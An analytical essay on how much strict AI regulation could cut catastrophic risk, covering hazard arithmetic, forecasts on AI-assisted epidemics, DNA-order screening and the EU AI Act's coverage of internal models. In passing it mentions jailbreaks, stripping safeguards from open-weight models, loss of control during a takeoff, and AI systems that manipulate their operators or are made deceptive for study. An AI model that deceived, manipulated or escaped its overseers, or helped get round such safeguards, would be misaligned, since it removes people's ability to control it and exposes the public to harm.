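# How much strict AI regulation could reduce near-term and long-term catastrophic risk

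## What counts as a strict rule and how risk reduction is measured

Regulation of artificial intelligence ranges from laws that make companies publish safety documents to proposals that would stop them from training new systems. People who want strict rules often argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which here means an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends human control. Opponents answer that such rules would cost a great deal and might achieve little. Both sides need to know how much a given rule would reduce the probability of catastrophe, but nobody can measure this from experience because no AI catastrophe has happened. The published estimates come from expert judgement, economic models and surveys of forecasters. They are hard to compare, partly because they use different definitions of "regulation", "near-term" and "reduce".

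### Strict rules on applications and on research

A strict rule is a binding rule that forbids, caps or halts an activity. A duty to disclose is not strict, however large the fine for ignoring it. State laws on frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time) in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Newer federal proposals go further. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models.

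What a strict rule can achieve depends on where it acts in the chain of events from an AI system to damage. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and the harm has wider effects. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a model to write convincing fraudulent emails, gets into an arms manufacturer's files and sells them to a foreign state. Rules on research act at the start of this chain, governing the training and development of more capable systems whether or not anyone outside the company ever uses them. Rules on applications act later, governing how companies release and sell systems and how people access and use them.

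The MONITOR Act, a US Senate bill, is a clear example of a rule on applications. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers of advanced models to get approval before each release. A law could also require practices that some developers already follow, such as releasing a system in stages or keeping it on their own servers, where they can filter requests and cut off customers who break the terms.

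For rules on research, the fullest menu is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from 2026 by a forecasting group. It has four options:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally;
- minimum shares of compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI systems) for outside customers and for published safety research, for example 70 and 25 percent, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable;
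- a lag, perhaps nine months, on the models that companies may use to do AI research;
- a cap on the existential risk that each company may create per month, for example 1 percent, with outside assessors as judges.

Some rules affect both research and applications, and it is sensible to classify them by the activity they directly restrict. A ban on publishing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has a copy can run and modify) still lets developers train any model they like. It limits access, so it counts as a rule on applications, even if it makes some training less profitable. The monthly risk cap is harder to classify, since a company could comply by withdrawing a dangerous model as well as by slowing its research. It counts as a rule on research because it also applies to unreleased systems and its purpose is to control the pace of development. The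 SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the House of Representatives, contains both kinds of rule. Its power to block a release is a rule on applications. Another clause, which is a rule on research, would let CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development.

Policy debates often distinguish instead between regulating models and regulating uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reject both as the main basis for frontier AI law and would regulate large developers as firms, with annual spending on AI research as one possible trigger. Their argument is about who a law covers, and a law covering firms could still contain rules on research or applications, or nothing stricter than disclosure.

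### Near-term and long-term risk

Near-term risk is the chance of a catastrophe between now and 2046. Long-term risk is the chance of one between 2046 and 2100, if none has happened before then. A near-term risk of 20 percent and a long-term risk of 10 percent combine to 28 percent by 2100, not 30, because the 10 percent applies only to the 80 percent of cases in which no catastrophe happens before 2046.

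"Near-term" and "long-term" refer here to when a catastrophe happens, so either can include misuse (harm that people cause on purpose with the help of AI) or loss of control (AI systems acting against human wishes when people cannot stop them). The evidence does not support treating misuse as the near-term risk and loss of control as the long-term one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found experts deeply divided on how likely loss of control is, and called its timing "unusually ambiguous". The AI Futures Project places the danger of loss of control in the takeoff, the period in which AI automates AI research and surpasses the best human experts. In its worked example, a full-speed takeoff lasts a year and a half. On that view, loss of control would be a near-term risk if takeoff begins at any point in the next 18 years. Misuse can also be a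 long-term risk, as it would be if a terrorist released a plague engineered with AI's help in 2070.

Forecasts of smaller events can also mislead. Some epidemic forecasts use a threshold of about 100,000 deaths, far short of catastrophe as defined here. A rule that prevents many such epidemics may not prevent the same share of the worst ones.

### Hazard and cumulative hazard

A probability over 20 years hides when the danger comes. For that, researchers use the hazard: the probability per month or year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazard added up over a period is the cumulative hazard, H. The risk over the period is then

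P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a simple case. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the formula turns that into a risk of about 11 percent. The answer is a little under 12 because a catastrophe can happen only once, so the later months count only if the earlier ones passed safely. At low levels the correction hardly matters. At high levels it is large: ten times the hazard, 0.1 a month, adds up to 1.2 over the year, which cannot be a probability at all, and the formula gives 70 percent.

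Cumulative hazard can also be calculated from risk, as H = −ln(1 − P), where ln is the natural logarithm. A risk of 50 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.69, and a risk of 75 percent to 1.39, which is exactly twice as much before rounding. The hazard doubles because facing a 50 percent risk twice leaves humanity a one-in-four chance of surviving, which is a 75 percent risk overall.

### Three ways to state one reduction

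The AI Futures Project guesses that a risk cap could lower the chance of an AI takeover from 75 to about 40 percent. That would be an absolute reduction of 35 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 47 percent. Cumulative hazard would fall from 1.39 to 0.51, a 63 percent reduction. All three figures are correct, so campaigners and sceptics could each choose the one that best supports their position.

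The gap between them depends on the starting risk. The table shows a rule that halves the cumulative hazard at every starting risk.

| Risk without the rule | Risk with the rule | Fall in percentage points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10% | 5.1% | 4.9 | 49% |
| 50% | 29.3% | 20.7 | 41% |
| 75% | 50.0% | 25.0 | 33% |
| 95% | 77.6% | 17.4 | 18% |

Two people can agree that a rule halves the hazard and still report different benefits. If one puts the starting risk at 2 percent and the other at 75 percent, the first will report a reduction of 1 percentage point and the second a reduction of 25. The reduction in points is largest at a starting risk of 75 percent. It is smaller above that because, when disaster is nearly certain, half the hazard is still enough to cause it most of the time.

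Medical researchers have argued for years over whether to report relative or absolute risk reduction. Zaitoon, Abdul-Ghani and DeFronzo (2026), in *Relative risk reduction is not enough*, cite a trial of the drug semaglutide in which 3.8 percent of treated patients had a major cardiovascular event over about 16 months, against 4.8 percent on placebo. The difference is one percentage point, or a 21 percent lower hazard. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* reviews research in which both laypeople and health professionals found a treatment more convincing when they saw the relative figure. Zaitoon and colleagues want trials to report both measures together, always with the time horizon. They add that relative effects usually carry over better from one population to another, while absolute effects depend heavily on the baseline risk. By the same reasoning, the share of hazard removed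 is the better measure for comparing AI rules across studies with different baselines, and the reduction in percentage points is better for judging what a rule is worth to the people living under it.

The share of the hazard that a rule removes can be estimated only roughly from published probabilities, because those probabilities average over possible worlds with different levels of risk. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, illustrate the problem by constructing a trial in which a treatment halves the hazard in two groups of patients, one frailer than the other. In the pooled data the hazard does not stay halved, because the frail patients drop out of the count faster in the untreated group. For AI, suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that advanced AI is very dangerous (a cumulative hazard of 3, or 95 percent risk) and that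 it is fairly safe (0.1, or about 10 percent). The overall risk is 52 percent. A rule that halves the hazard in either world lowers the overall risk to 41 percent, but anyone who works backwards from those two averages will conclude that the rule removed only 28 percent of the hazard. The estimate is roughest when the forecaster is most torn about how dangerous AI is.

### Coverage, compliance and effectiveness

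The share of the total hazard that a rule removes is coverage times compliance times effectiveness. Coverage is the share of the dangerous activity that the rule applies to. Compliance is the share of that covered activity in which people obey the rule. Effectiveness is the share of the hazard that the rule removes where people obey it. If any of the three is below 100%, the rule removes only part of the hazard.

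Air-pollution regulators have long forecast a rule's effect on emissions by multiplying three fractions. The National Emissions Collaborative's *Instructions for Providing Control Measure Information for State-Specific Rules* lists these as the share of emissions a control device removes, the share of planned cuts the programme achieves in practice, and the share of emissions that comes from facilities under the rule. Subtracting the product from 1 gives the share of emissions that remains.

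Suppose a law obliges AI companies to block certain dangerous requests. It applies to 80 percent of the dangerous activity, companies obey it in 70 percent of what it covers, and obedience removes 60 percent of the hazard. Then

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336

and the law removes about a third of the hazard, although none of the three figures looks like failure. A starting risk of 75 percent would fall to 60, and one of 10 percent to just under 7. Perfect compliance would raise the share removed to 48 percent, and perfect blocking to 56 percent.

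The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. Each share has to be weighted by danger, not by the number of companies or models. If the 30 percent of activity that escapes compliance accounts for half of the covered hazard, the right figure for compliance is 0.5, and the law removes 24 percent. Coverage can also be lower than it looks. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier systems at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it almost certainly fell below the threshold, and add that such thresholds give companies a reason to keep models just under them. Timing also matters, because a rule cannot remove hazard that has already accrued. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures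 would take effect after 18 months, which is as long as the whole takeoff in the AI Futures Project's example.

### Delaying risk and removing it

The product above describes a rule on applications fairly well. The rule lowers the hazard while it is in force, but models keep getting more capable. If the government repeals the rule, the hazard returns, probably at a higher level because the models are stronger by then. A rule that stays in force may also become less effective. Bernardi and colleagues point to the falling cost of building a model of given ability. The computing for GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As more and smaller groups become able to build a dangerous system, restrictions on the big companies' releases cover less of the danger. Safeguards have a similar weakness,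 because a small team with a copy of the weights can often remove them cheaply.

Rules on research delay the arrival of dangerous systems, and delay alone can greatly change the near-term risk figure without making anyone safer in the end. If a takeoff would come in 2040 and carry a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, a rule that delays it to 2050 and changes nothing else cuts near-term risk from that source from 50 percent to zero and raises long-term risk from zero to 50 percent. The chance of surviving to 2100 stays the same.

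A delay can even increase risk. Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes two kinds of hazard. State hazard comes from the presence of a model with a given capability, and it builds up every month the model is in use. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model with unknown properties, and it depends on how much capability increases, not on how fast. A slowdown spreads the same steps over more months, so state hazard grows while step hazard stays the same. During a pause there is no step hazard, but the state hazard of existing models continues.

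In an invented example, an 18-month takeoff has a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a total step hazard of 0.8. The cumulative hazard is 0.98, which gives a risk of 62 percent. Extending the takeoff to 36 months without improving safety raises the cumulative hazard to 1.16 and the risk to 69 percent. If researchers use the extra months to halve both kinds of hazard, the cumulative hazard is 0.58 and the risk falls to 44 percent.

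In Gan's model, the time is spent on safety research, which means finding methods to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend, to see what happens inside them and to test them. Bernardi and colleagues would add preparation outside the laboratories, such as better defences against cyberattack. Such knowledge and defences can keep protecting people after the rule has lapsed, so a temporary rule on research could permanently remove some risk. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

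## Safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics

Of the rules on AI applications, those against using AI to build a virus have the most direct published estimate of their effect. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and practised forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how that risk would change if large language models (the systems behind chatbots) reached certain abilities, and how it would change again with particular safeguards in place.

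The panel had 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters, whom the institute invited for their results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Some of the experts were faculty members of leading molecular biology laboratories, and others worked at think tanks or had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Twenty-seven of the 46 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work, which is useful because the forecast depends on both how hard it is to make a virus in a laboratory and who would try.

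### The forecasts and the safeguards

With no assumption about AI, the median expert put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3 percent for the year, or about once in 330 years. The institute then described thirteen scenarios in which AI had gained some new ability. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median for that scenario was 1.5 percent, five times the baseline. Several other scenarios raised the median by about as much, and the generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

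The institute assessed the safeguards with a different kind of scenario, in which experts had to assume that AI had enabled either 10 or 50 percent of non-experts to synthesize living influenza virus. In the 50 percent version, their median risk estimate was 1.25 percent, which dropped to 0.4 percent with the safeguards.

The safeguards consisted of these requirements:

- Frontier models would have to be proprietary, with "closed weights", so that users could reach them only through the company that made them.
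- Companies would have to protect the models against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or disguising a request so that a model answers when it should refuse.
- Major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to check who is ordering and what the ordered sequence could be used for.

The institute counts the first two as one measure and the third as another. In its headline finding, it mentions jailbreak protection and DNA screening but leaves out the strictest part of the package, closed weights, which is in effect a ban on publishing the weights of frontier models.

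The 0.4 percent forecast is for all of these measures together, and a government that adopted only some of them should expect a smaller reduction in risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the AI safeguards and the DNA screening each cut the risk by the same proportion and worked independently. Each would then leave 57 percent of the risk, so either one alone would lower it from 1.25 percent to about 0.7 percent.

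Screening is also more a biotechnology rule than an AI rule. It applies when someone who already knows what to build tries to buy the material, and it works equally well against people who have never used a chatbot. The forecast therefore reflects the combined effect of AI and biotechnology regulation, and 0.4 percent is too optimistic a figure for what AI regulation could achieve alone.

### How much of the risk the package removes

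Lowering the annual risk from 1.25 to 0.4 percent is a reduction of 0.85 percentage points, or 68 percent of the total risk. AI raises the annual risk from 0.3 to 1.25 percent, an increase of 0.95 points, so the safeguards offset 89 percent of the risk that AI adds.

The forecasts cover one year, so the ten-year figures below assume that the annual rate stays the same, which the experts did not say.

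| Scenario | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI lets half of non-experts synthesize influenza | 1.25% | 11.8% |
| The same, with all the safeguards | 0.4% | 3.9% |

So the package would reduce the risk by about 8 percentage points over a decade. This assumes a constant rate, which is convenient but not very plausible. Models will improve, people will find new jailbreaks, and DNA synthesis will probably get cheaper, all of which would raise the risk in later years. Better vaccines and faster detection of outbreaks would lower it.

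A smaller problem is that the 68 percent compares the medians of two separate sets of answers. The expert in the middle of one set may not be in the middle of the other, so the typical expert may have had a somewhat larger or smaller reduction in mind.

A more serious obstacle to using the estimate here is that its threshold of 100,000 deaths is far below a catastrophe. If one in a hundred of these epidemics grew into a catastrophe (an invented figure), the safeguards would lower the ten-year risk of catastrophe from about 0.13 to 0.04 percent, a reduction of less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even this is probably too high, because the safeguards would likely stop a smaller share of the worst epidemics than of lesser ones. Refusals and order checks hinder a lone amateur copying a known virus more than a trained team with its own laboratory and money, and such a team seems more likely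 to produce something that threatens a large share of humanity.

### A test that AI had already passed

Most of the experts expected AI to reach the abilities in the scenarios between 2030 and 2040, but they were wrong by years on the virology test. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, compared models with human virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team in April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached another listed ability, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

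If the experts meant their conditional forecast literally, this news should have raised the median risk estimate from 0.3 to about 1.5 percent. A later survey by the same institute suggests that forecasters did not react that way. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a panel of 77 people made up of 30 generalist forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The institute recruited them after August 2025, when o3 had been out for months. Their median for 2028 was still 0.3 percent, even though the question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.

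The two panels had different members, so the comparison is rough. Some people on the second panel may not have known about the o3 result, or may have known about it but thought a written test was a poor guide to what happens in a laboratory. Taking the two surveys together, I still think the jump to 1.5 percent was too large a reaction to a test score.

### The laboratory trial and the forecasts of it

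Better evidence on what AI adds to laboratory work comes from a randomized trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Of the 153, 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off.

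Participants received goals but no instruction or protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Three core tasks represented the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells.

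Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference easily explained by chance. AI users did better at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. In DNA assembly, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

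So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. After seeing the results, they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a slight hindrance and a substantial benefit, but not enough help for half of all amateurs to build a virus.

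The result should reassure people about beginners using mid-2025 models, but about little else. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so a real attempt would be harder. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models are now more than a year old. The study did not include trained biologists, who can tell when a model is wrong and know what to ask next. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

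Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict them. The median forecast was that 12 percent would succeed with the internet alone and 27 percent with AI. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30 and 40 percent. The generalist forecasters came closest, predicting 8 and 16 percent, but still expected AI to double the success rate. The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain.

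Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. This is a modest change for people who had expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it is not unreasonable, because the forecast also covers laboratory accidents, which have little to do with whether amateurs can use a chatbot, and a trial of 2025 models is limited evidence about 2028.

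The forecasters said their median risk would rise to 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 percent without. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3 percent. The earlier panel gave a very similar estimate, 1.25 percent, for a world in which half of non-experts can synthesize influenza. The questions differ, but the agreement makes it seem less likely that the earlier estimate was due to who happened to be on the panel.

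It is unclear how near that world is. The forecasters expected 7 percent of AI users to complete the core tasks if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. But forecasters have underestimated AI on the virology test and overestimated it in the laboratory, and there is no record of sophisticated biological attacks that they could use to correct their forecasts.

The safeguards save 0.85 points a year only if AI gives half of non-experts the ability to make influenza. No one has observed AI doing this, though it may in the future. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected saving from that scenario is 0.085 points a year, and if the chance is 50 percent, it is about 0.43.

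### Open weights

The forecast of 0.4 percent also assumes frontier models are closed. Many developers publish their models' weights, and capable open-weight models are already on computers around the world. Open weights weaken the package's access measures more than its screening.

Jailbreak protection works best when the model runs on the company's own servers, where the company can fix a weakness once someone finds it. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can remove the protection. A later law can forbid new releases but cannot recall the copies people already have.

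How much this matters depends on how capable a model must be to be dangerous. The best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, so dangerous help should reach the public some time after closed models can provide it. In April 2025, o3 matched virologists on a written test. If that level of skill is enough to be dangerous, open models have probably reached it already. But participants in Active Site's trial used models without safety classifiers, roughly as someone with an unprotected open model would, and gained little. If models become dangerous only when they can guide an amateur through the whole process, a rule on weights could still be adopted in time.

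The rule would have to reach developers in every country that can build such a model. An American ban would not bind a Chinese company such as DeepSeek, and one sufficiently capable published model would defeat the rule for everyone. In terms of the earlier calculation, the rule could cover 95 percent of companies but close to none of the danger. Under the equal split assumed above, losing the AI safeguards entirely would leave the annual risk at about 0.7 percent instead of 0.4, with DNA screening providing all the remaining risk reduction.

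### The law on DNA orders

Screening DNA orders has the advantage that it applies whichever AI model a person used. Laboratories commonly order DNA online from specialised companies. Companies that screen orders compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and verify the customer's identity. Some laboratories now make DNA themselves with benchtop synthesizers, which need separate controls.

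The experts assumed that major economies had made screening compulsory. The United States has done so only in part. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, describes a policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA or RNA sequence), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised.

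The policy replaces a 2024 framework that also tied screening to federal funding but relied largely on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. Under the new policy, NIST, the federal standards agency, will test the screening systems and try to get dangerous orders past them. An institution that violates the rules can lose its funding and be barred from federal money for up to five years. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

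The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A supplier with federal customers may choose to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. This gap matters because an amateur with bad intentions is unlikely to be federally funded. A future president could also revise the policy without Congress.

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, gives several American researchers' reactions to a new US policy on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to carry it out. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder but worried that people could evade the length threshold by splitting an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out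 that many benchtop DNA synthesizers are already in use and that the policy only encourages manufacturers to take them back. She added that some ways of altering a pathogen don't require made-to-order DNA, and she would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness.

Congress could close the funding gap. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would make screening mandatory for every provider that sells to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests. H.R. 10197 has been with the House Energy and Commerce Committee since 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither bill is law, and either will have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January.

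Support for compulsory screening is unusually broad. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, together with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, signed an open letter calling for it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers have a commercial reason to support it as well as a public-interest one, because those that screen now compete with firms that save money by not screening.

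Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell to American customers. That would not help with suppliers that sell only at home.

Even advocates of screening do not expect complete coverage soon. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) aims for more than 80 percent of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second target applies only to providers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random provider would meet effective screening 72 percent of the time. A determined buyer would not choose at random, so Monrad and colleagues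 also want to keep it unclear which providers might let an order through. The experts' forecast of a 0.4 percent risk with screening already in force was for 2028, two years before the target date.

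## The EU's restrictions on high-risk uses

The epidemic forecasts concern one misuse of AI and rules designed to stop it, while the European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, covers AI across the whole economy. The Act sorts systems mainly by what people use them for, puts heavier duties on riskier uses, and binds any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever it is based. Lawmakers wrote it to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Most of its restrictions have little to do with catastrophe, but its rules for the most capable general-purpose models are an exception.

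### The tiers and their dates

| Part of the Act | Examples | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | No sale or use | February 2025 (two later bans: December 2026) |
| High-risk uses, stand-alone | Hiring, education, credit, policing | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, a check before sale | 2 December 2027 |
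| High-risk uses, in regulated products | Medical devices | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| Uses that need transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The most capable models | Testing, risk mitigation, incident reports | August 2025 |

Article 5 of the Act originally banned eight uses of AI, including manipulating people into harmful decisions, predicting crimes from someone's personality alone, and building facial recognition databases from photos scraped off the internet. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. A 2026 amendment also banned systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Fines for breaking the bans run up to €35 million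 or 7 percent of a company's turnover.

The Act permits "high-risk" uses if companies meet its requirements, so the name can mislead readers who know the term from the debate about catastrophe. For example, a company may sell software that screens job applicants if it manages the risks, documents the system, lets humans oversee it and shows before sale that it meets the requirements. These duties go further than disclosure, because a system that fails them may not go on the market.

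The restrictions also do not apply yet. The duties for stand-alone systems were due in August 2026, but the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment also clarifies the grace period for products already on sale. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies after the deadline without meeting the duties, until it significantly changes the design.

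For general-purpose models, the duties apply to the model itself, regardless of how people use it. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the main test for it is whether training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. A developer can argue that its model is safe despite its size, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can update the criteria as the technology changes.

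Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) states that developers of these models must run adversarial tests and assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks that arise during development. They must also notify the Commission and report incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

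### Which routes to catastrophe the Act touches

The EU's ten bans address almost none of the catastrophic risks from AI. The ban on manipulative systems comes closest, since an AI system acting against its operators might well try to manipulate them. But no company would knowingly sell such a system, and banning its sale does not help anyone recognise it. One EU country proposed also banning AI intended to produce or spread malware that could damage critical infrastructure. The Commission replied that other EU laws already seemed to cover this danger, and added the proposal to a list for monitoring.

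Critical infrastructure is the high-risk use relevant to catastrophic risk. AI that serves as a safety component in an electricity network, for example, will need testing and human oversight. A failed power grid could kill many people, but nowhere near a large share of humanity. The other high-risk uses, such as hiring, exam monitoring and credit scoring, can seriously harm individuals without leading to catastrophe.

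Suppose, using invented figures, that the high-risk uses account for 2 percent of total catastrophic risk and that the duties remove half of that. Total risk would then fall by 1 percent, for example from 10 percent to 9.9 percent.

Any larger direct effect has to come from the rules on general-purpose models. These rules can cover the kind of misuse discussed in the previous section, because developers have to look for dangerous abilities and address them. They can also cover loss of control. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) notes that the code of practice for these models lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Companies that sign the code also agree to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. This commitment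 is the closest the Act and its code come to a strict rule on research, but signing is voluntary and companies judge their own risks.

The benefit also depends on what developers would have done without the law. Most frontier companies already test their models and publish safety frameworks, so the Act removes only the risk that those voluntary practices leave. The Act could still matter a good deal if commercial pressure would otherwise have led a company to drop its tests.

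The Act also doesn't cover military AI, which the Commission treats as a matter for national governments. It therefore does nothing about catastrophes that might start with AI in weapons or command systems.

### Research and models used only inside companies

Article 2 of the Act has two exemptions for research. The first covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The second covers all research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. According to Recital 25, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, the EU wanted to respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research.

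Lawmakers kept to this approach in 2026. Even the new ban on intimate images lets developers build the technical capability to make them, and it applies to developers only once the system goes on the market or into service. This makes sense for intimate images, because the harm comes from use, but it is a weaker approach to loss of control, where the danger may lie in the capability itself.

Companies often have a model to themselves alone for a while before they sell it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. A company could also never release a model and use it to build the next one, which is how a takeoff would probably begin. Whether the Act covers such internal use is an open question, and Pistillo's memorandum goes through the arguments.

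Several parts of the Act, along with the Commission's guidelines, support the view that it covers AI a company uses internally. The Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. People in an EU office who use a system their employer built could count as its "deployers". The Act also applies to companies outside Europe if the output of their systems is used in the EU, for example when an American company sends an internal model's research results to European staff. The Commission's guidelines list a general-purpose model "used for internal processes" as an example of a model placed on the market.

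The main argument against coverage is that the duties for general-purpose models begin only when a company places the model on the market. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Recital 97 adds that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

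Pistillo's best answer to this is that companies rarely use a bare model for serious internal work. They build it into a system with tools, computing resources and permissions. Under recital 97, a model also counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. If regulators accept this reading, the AI Act would cover most internal use of frontier models with a link to the EU.

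The scientific research exemption could still exclude some of it. Pistillo bases the test for what counts as scientific on the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes controlled experiments using less than a tonne of a substance a year from research aimed at developing a product. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers make deceptive to study how deception arises, but not a system that helps a company train its next commercial model. The analogy is reasonable, but a company's lawyers could argue that automated AI research is science too.

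A harder problem is that the Act may not cover models used only outside the EU. It is unclear how regulators will interpret "in the Union", and an American company could let only its American staff use a model and keep the results out of its European offices. If half of the catastrophic hazard came from models used this way, the Act could remove at most the other half, even if every company complied and the duties worked perfectly.

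Academic researchers may have less protection than the exemption suggests. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that lawmakers did not account for the common practice of publishing on open platforms alongside a scientific paper. The Act might therefore apply to a university group that shares a modest model, but not to a company that keeps a far more powerful one to itself.

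### The Commission's review of the lists

The European Commission must review the banned and high-risk lists every year. Its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), contains no estimate of catastrophic risk avoided, and the method it used could not have produced one.

The Commission consulted EU governments, received 547 responses to a public consultation, and reviewed 3,791 incidents that an OECD database had collected, mostly from the media, between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. The Commission examined about 30 percent more closely. Roughly two thirds of these concerned practices that the Act bans or might ban, and the rest concerned high-risk areas such as biometric identification and border control.

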